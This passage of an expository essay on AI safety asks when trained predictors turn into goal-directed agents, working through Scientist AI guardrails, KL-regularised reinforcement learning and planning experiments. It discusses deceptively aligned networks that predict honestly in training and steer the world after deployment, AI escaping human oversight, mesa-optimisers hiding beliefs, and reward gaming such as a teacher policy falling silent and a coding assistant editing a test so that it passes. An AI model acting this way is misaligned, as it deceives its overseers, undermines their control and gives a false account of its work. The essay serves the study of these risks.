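The appeal to generality supports the conclusion that a good predictor will be able to plan, but not that it will use planning to choose its own predictions.

Critics of the essay also objected that gradient updates weaken any part of the network that makes a forecast worse in order to make later events easier to predict. Because the training data are fixed, the worse forecast brings no later benefit, as in the example with runs of nonsense tokens.

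The essay's defender replied that a consequentialist could predict honestly throughout training and start steering the world afterward, as a deceptively aligned network would. Until it understood its situation, it could only predict honestly. A critic answered that a network could also predict honestly in training and then crash after deployment, or show a picture of a paperclip. All these networks have the same training loss, and nobody expects training to produce the one that crashes or the one that shows a paperclip.

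The comparison with a crash isn't quite fair, since planning machinery helps with prediction and a hidden crash doesn't. But the critic also argued that because gradient descent improves networks gradually, a perfect deceiver would probably have to develop from an imperfect one. The imperfect one would sometimes mistake training for deployment and make a worse prediction. Gradient descent could correct this by making the network better at recognising training, but it would probably be easier to remove the attempt to influence the world.

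The gradient objection works only if the benefits of steering can't affect which network training produces. Several training arrangements break this condition:

- Developers choose among finished predictors, or among saved versions of one predictor, by their accuracy after deployment.
- A reinforcement learning method rewards the predictor for accurate forecasts of events that it can influence. It can then give an earlier forecast credit for making later ones easier.
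- A search method tries random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve accuracy in deployment. It doesn't hold the outcomes fixed, as ordinary gradient descent does.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem for the objection when training continues on outcomes observed after deployment, because they lose no accuracy. If a predictor publishes a 0.95 probability of a bank run and 95% of the banks then have runs, ordinary training updates won't tend to change the forecast.

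A company could create these incentives without meaning to. Its engineers might ask a predictor about the coming month, compute the loss when the month ends, and think of this as ordinary supervised learning. If they then kept whichever version had done best, they would be selecting partly for influence over the events being predicted.

### Training without a reward for consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI that would remove such incentives. Its predictor, *Q*, gives the probability that a statement is true. Ordinary code around it, the scaffold, decides what to ask and which answers to release. Training moves *Q* toward the Bayesian posterior:

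$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Here *P*₀ is a prior over possible explanations of the world, *Dₙ* is a fixed dataset of *n* observations, and *Pₙ* is the prior updated on those observations.

Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would lead to. Developers can record the effects of deployed answers, but they may use these records only as data for a later training run. *Q* can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, since training is allowed to penalise it for wrong forecasts.

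The formal definition uses symmetry. Consider a transformation σ that rearranges possible futures without changing the past or any probability under the prior. Applying it to a predictor gives a predictor σ*Q* that treats the rearranged futures as *Q* treated the originals. A training loss *J* is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every such σ, and the training updates must have the same symmetry. If a loss favoured one of two equally accurate predictors because it brought about a preferred future, swapping that future with an equally likely one would reverse the preference, so the loss would break the rule.

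In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because any pull toward 5 must be matched by an equal pull toward −5. It could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant. They don't require this of partly trained predictors, which will make lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that the requirement on training is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

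### Recording statements as claims

A consequence-invariant predictor could still learn to imitate people with goals. To prevent this, the Scientist AI dataset distinguishes facts from claims. It records direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something a particular source said. For example, it would include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but it wouldn't include the FAQ's claim as a fact.

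A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could explain each record. If a record reports a claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true, so *Q* has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. A user can then ask whether a medicine works, whereas a next-token predictor might continue the text as a seller of fake cures would.

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this conversion but don't give a finished method. They also assume that *Q* will learn what a plain factual question means in fields where almost all the data are claims. They argue that a single fact often explains what many sources say, so a model that represents the fact should fit the data better, but they treat this as something researchers still have to test.

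### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts?

Scientist AI treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects. *Q* must be able to answer questions about what would happen if the system published a particular number. This would prevent the drift in the example with A and B, which happened because the system ignored its own influence. Before the scaffold releases an answer *q* to a question *y* in context *x*, it looks for one that satisfies

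$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

The "do" means we consider the effects of publishing *q*, without treating its publication as evidence about the past. For the bank, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 all satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest probability of harm, which here is 0.05. If no answer satisfies the equation, the scaffold can choose one that comes close.

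A guardrail also withholds any answer that *Q* predicts would raise the log odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. If 10% of banks would suffer runs without a forecast, publishing 0.95 would raise the log odds of a run from −2.2 to 2.9, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block that forecast. Publishing 0.05 would lower the log odds, so the guardrail would allow it. The system still influences how many banks have runs, but through rules that people chose and can inspect.

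### A bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor

Even without a reward for consequences, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm above an acceptable limit, compared with withholding every answer. They consider harms, such as a system escaping human oversight, that require many coordinated errors or very large ones.

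To bound the probability of such a predictor, they group predictors into bands with similar losses. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any band. The theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training has produced a dangerous predictor at step } t) \le C \times R$$

At any step, the predictor is in one of the bands, and in each band the probability that it is dangerous is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than *C* × *R* either. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

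The theorem assumes that *C* is finite, and the bound is useful only if the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it for any real system. Their argument that *R* is small relies on how many errors must fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

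They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. If one predictor in a million contains a single mechanism that causes all 10,000 errors, the share is at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, however unlikely the errors would be separately. A subagent with its own goal would be such a mechanism, so the calculation doesn't address the case that worries people most.

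They argue that *C* should be small because training doesn't directly select for dangerous predictors. Training could increase the share of such predictors only if danger happened to be connected to something that training does respond to. The essay on consequentialist predictors suggests one possible connection. If gradient descent favours networks with general planning machinery, and those networks are more often dangerous, then *C* could be large even though training never rewards consequences.

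Nobody can currently calculate either factor. Researchers can't estimate *R* at low losses just by sampling random networks, because those networks almost never predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Does the bound cover an inner optimiser?

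Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that training could produce a mesa-optimiser with a goal nobody rewarded. They reply that the cause of a predictor's errors doesn't matter. When the loss is zero, *Q* equals the posterior on every question, so a separate goal cannot alter its answers. When the loss is above zero, a mesa-optimiser could cause the harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and they expect such patterns to be rare at any given loss. If it gave false explanations for its answers, the probabilities of the statements involved would tend to conflict, which would also raise the loss.

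But wrong answers in very rare situations hardly raise the average loss, and the general argument for imitation has the same weakness. The proposal requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight, but this helps only if training includes questions like the ones the predictor would get wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a mesa-optimiser could have beliefs that never appear in its written explanations, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

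They also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, since many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together cause harm. They also measure danger by the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal may not count. The guarantee doesn't cover honest errors from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or datasets and priors designed to cause harm. It also excludes attacks through malicious inputs, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor.

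The design's predictor must train only on data that separate facts from claims, so the design doesn't start from a pretrained language model. The argument therefore doesn't apply to current language models, which learn from ordinary text.

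## What changes when a predictor is trained further by policy gradient?

Most of the arguments about predictors assume that training scores only accuracy. Leading language models go through a second stage, in which developers sample outputs from the model and use a policy-gradient method to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. Those arguments therefore apply only to the base model, which is the model at the end of the first stage.

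The reward may come from a model of people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same standard objective for both and notes that many algorithms used in practice only approximate it.

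### A reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here *y* is a complete output for some prompt, *r* its reward, π₀ the base model and π the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the base model. β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

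*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy by setting the derivative for each output to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant λ, which becomes part of *Z*, makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output's new probability is therefore its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

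Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.999. The rare answer earns a reward of 1, the common one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for the rare answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, so its weight is 22.0 against 0.999 for the other. Its probability rises to 22.0/23.0, or about 0.96. The table shows how much depends on β:

| Base probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
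|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the base model rarely gives the rewarded answer, and does so only when it plans several steps ahead, further training can make it usually plan. The model may already have had this ability, just as Maia-2 had chess knowledge that it didn't use when predicting weak players. But the reward depends only on the output, so training raises the probability of a memorised answer just as much if it gets the same reward.

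The formula describes the optimum, which training may never reach. A policy-gradient method can only reinforce outputs it samples, and 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including an output whose probability is one in a million.

### Choosing early tokens for their consequences

The same formula determines the probability of the first token:

$$\pi^*(y_1) \propto \pi_0(y_1)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_1\big]$$

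Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A, 1% of its continuations earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy begins with A more than 99% of the time. Next-token training would leave the probability at 50%. Reward training isn't consequence-invariant and favours models that behave like agents, though a model could learn "begin with A" as a stored rule without representing what follows.

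*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior and the reward factor as evidence. On this view, the trained model resembles a predictor conditioned on success. But reward can shift probabilities much more than conditioning does. In the earlier factory example, the reckless plan succeeded 80 percentage points more often than the cautious one, and conditioning on success raised its probability from 10% to 50%. If success instead earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the reckless plan by e⁸, or about 2,981. This raises its probability from 10% to 99.7%, even if the prompt doesn't mention success.

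### Does the penalty keep the model's behaviour human?

Cohen and colleagues argue in "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" that developers can't count on a model to stay close to what people do just because it is close to a predictor of people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison. Training a predictor ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not that it gives zero probability to what they never do. Suppose no accountant would ever wire a client's money to a stranger, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of 0.001. If a reward raised that probability to 0.96, as in the worked case, the trained model's divergence from the base model would be only 6.4 nats, while its divergence from real accountants would be infinite.

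Their theorem concerns the ideal predictor from Christiano's argument, which weights every program by its length. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that predicts people. Build another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The new program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits define the event, the reward and a search for actions that earn it.
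3. The event has never happened, so the two programs have always made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can favour the original. The new program keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the original's weight.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives the high-reward behaviour a probability of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup>. An agent can follow that behaviour all the time at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

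If Δ were 20, for example, the behaviour would have a probability of about one in a million, and the total penalty for following it over the rest of the agent's life would be at most 13.9 nats. If the agent then writes 10,000 tokens, the penalty averages at most about 0.0014 nats per token.

More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, some simple events that had never happened before do occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

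The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe. A predictor that acts on its own predictions would produce the strange behaviour about one time in a million, whereas an agent trained on reward has a reason to seek it out. But the theorem shows only that the penalty allows a policy that does so. Training might not find that policy, and it is dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward requires doing something harmful.

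### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral, an open language model. The policy wrote a teacher's side of a 256-token conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded, according to a separate sentiment model. The researchers designed the network so that the policy couldn't exceed a fixed limit on total KL divergence, either 10 or 20 nats.

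With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many of them could fit in the conversation. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used almost none of it, because the base model already gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy used almost all of it on the same strategy but carried it out less reliably.

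A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, so a low divergence per token doesn't mean a conversation looks normal.

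The result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the researchers acknowledge that it supports only part of their theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the policy could exploit, but the experiment doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple.

One proposal is to use a more pessimistic base model, which would assign each action the lowest probability it gets from any sufficiently plausible explanation of the data. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the base model gives it 0, and the agent would incur an infinite penalty for taking it. The probabilities assigned this way can sum to less than 1, and the system would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this model is at least as close to the real demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently.

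Readers of an online summary of Cohen and colleagues' paper disagreed about how far the problem extends. One thought that if a system can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards generalise further, since we might reward a cure for malaria even if it took some steps we would never have thought of. If so, a penalty strict enough to exclude strange methods that are harmful may also exclude useful ones.

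### Rewarding goals that a predictor already represents

An experiment with small models shows how further training can let a predictor's representation of a goal control behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions and next observations of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. The agents moved on a grid with walls in one environment and controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in the other. The training data contained observations and actions, but no rewards or descriptions of the goals.

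In the grid world, linear probes could read which location an agent was heading for, and they became more accurate as the agent's behaviour gave more evidence. To test whether these representations could control behaviour, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate controller for each location. A controller changes the activations halfway through the network:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

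Here *e* is the residual stream and *U* is the controller's matrix. For instance, when the controller for blue is on, the network's predicted actions take the robot to the blue location. Switching controllers in the right order made the frozen networks complete longer sequences of locations, in orders that had never appeared in training.

They then trained another network to choose the controllers and decide when to switch. It had no labels for the goals, but in training it received the whole sequence of activations, including later ones. It learned to switch when the agent in the data changed its destination.

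Finally, the researchers added reinforcement learning, with a single reward given only if the system visited every location in the right order. Training the predictor with GRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, failed because only about one random attempt in a million succeeded. In "internal RL", the policy instead chose among controllers, each of which stayed on until the next switch. If a task has four destinations and there are ten to choose from, about one random sequence in 10,000 is right, however many steps each journey takes.

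Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. They included CompILE (an earlier method for finding reusable sequences of actions), a version of internal RL that could change controllers at every step, and a version that trained the predictor and the controller network together from the start. Learning to predict first seems to have produced representations that the controller network could use.

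The argument that a predictor contains an agent lacked an explanation of how a represented goal gains control of the outputs. In this experiment, the researchers supplied that connection, and reward determined which goals the system pursued and when. The predictor's weights never changed, so the same network could be part of a predictor or an agent, depending on the arrangement. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on these tasks, and the experiment doesn't show that it would make this connection. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that the environments were simple and carefully controlled.

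### Is there a trade-off between predicting and acting?

Reward training makes some models worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained by RLHF. The comparison covered nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in the conversations. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on each collection didn't close the gap.

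The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. They gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the same question, many contained the same phrases in the same order. On average, about a quarter of the answers shared a passage roughly a sentence long. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they act as an implicit blueprint for the answer.

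Probes could also decode the next few tokens more easily from an RLHF model's activations than from a base model's, but this would happen with any text that is easier to predict. A model might repeat a phrase because of a plan or a habit, and the researchers didn't change the activations to find out which. By Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, anchor spans aren't yet evidence of planning.

Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off between predicting text and acting may be fundamental. An agent with a long task needs to predict its own later actions so that it can prepare for them. A predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. A model with limited capacity may therefore have to give up some of one ability to improve the other.

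For prompts where the reward favours some outputs over others, the conflict follows from the objective. In the worked case, training lowers the probability of the base model's usual answer from 99.9% to about 4%. If people give that answer 99.9% of the time, the trained model's average loss is 3.1 nats higher than the base model's. But the objective doesn't require a model to get worse at predicting an encyclopedia article because developers rewarded it for helpful answers. A model with enough capacity could learn to do both, or a system could use separate models for predicting and acting, as Li and colleagues suggest.

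### Do models plan more after further training?

Comparisons of base models with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, give mixed results. On Hanna and Ameisen's article task, the base versions of Qwen-3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing "an" when the planned noun required it. On the "is" or "are" task, the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is", although the base models could also work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen think the training data explain the difference, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning often involves mathematics.

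Maar and colleagues ran their rhyming experiments on base and tuned versions of nearly every model. The tuned versions generally rhymed better, but the base versions also passed the regeneration test for backward planning. Next-token training therefore seems to be enough for this kind of planning.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined how the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 handles short programming problems. In one problem, the tuned model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Before it wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, it had features for the "1" it would later use to select the second element. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1" and failed the test.

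The base model also planned on these problems, though less successfully. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. They had selected problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only match it or do worse. But the base model consistently solved the problems that didn't involve planning, so the selection doesn't fully explain its worse performance on the planning problems.

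None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reward, because instruction tuning usually also includes training on example answers. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but haven't tested, that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan than next-token training does. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during next-token training, the text still supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". During reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the "a" it wrote.

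### What can deployed systems tell us about predictors?

Suppose a deployed coding assistant can't make a program pass a test, so it edits the test. The model may have learned this from programmers who did the same, or reward training may have made it common because passing tests earned a reward. The software around the model may also have prompted it to keep trying until the test passed. To find the cause, we could run the base model and several versions saved during reward training with the same software and prompts. If the behaviour becomes common only during reward training, it is evidence about what the reward favoured, but little evidence about what prediction alone produces.

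The trained assistant's behavior is some evidence about the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of about 22,026. If the assistant edits a test in a particular way 10% of the time, the base model must have given that output a probability of at least about five in a million. But this is weak evidence of a goal there, since a cautious predictor gives some probability to many things people never do. If developers train in several rounds and measure each penalty from the latest model, the factors multiply and the evidence becomes weaker still.

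Safety tests on a base model may also be poor evidence of how it will behave after reward training. If the base model does something harmful once in 100,000 samples, a test of 10,000 samples will probably not include that behavior, but a reward advantage of 1 with β at 0.1 could raise the behavior's frequency to 18%.
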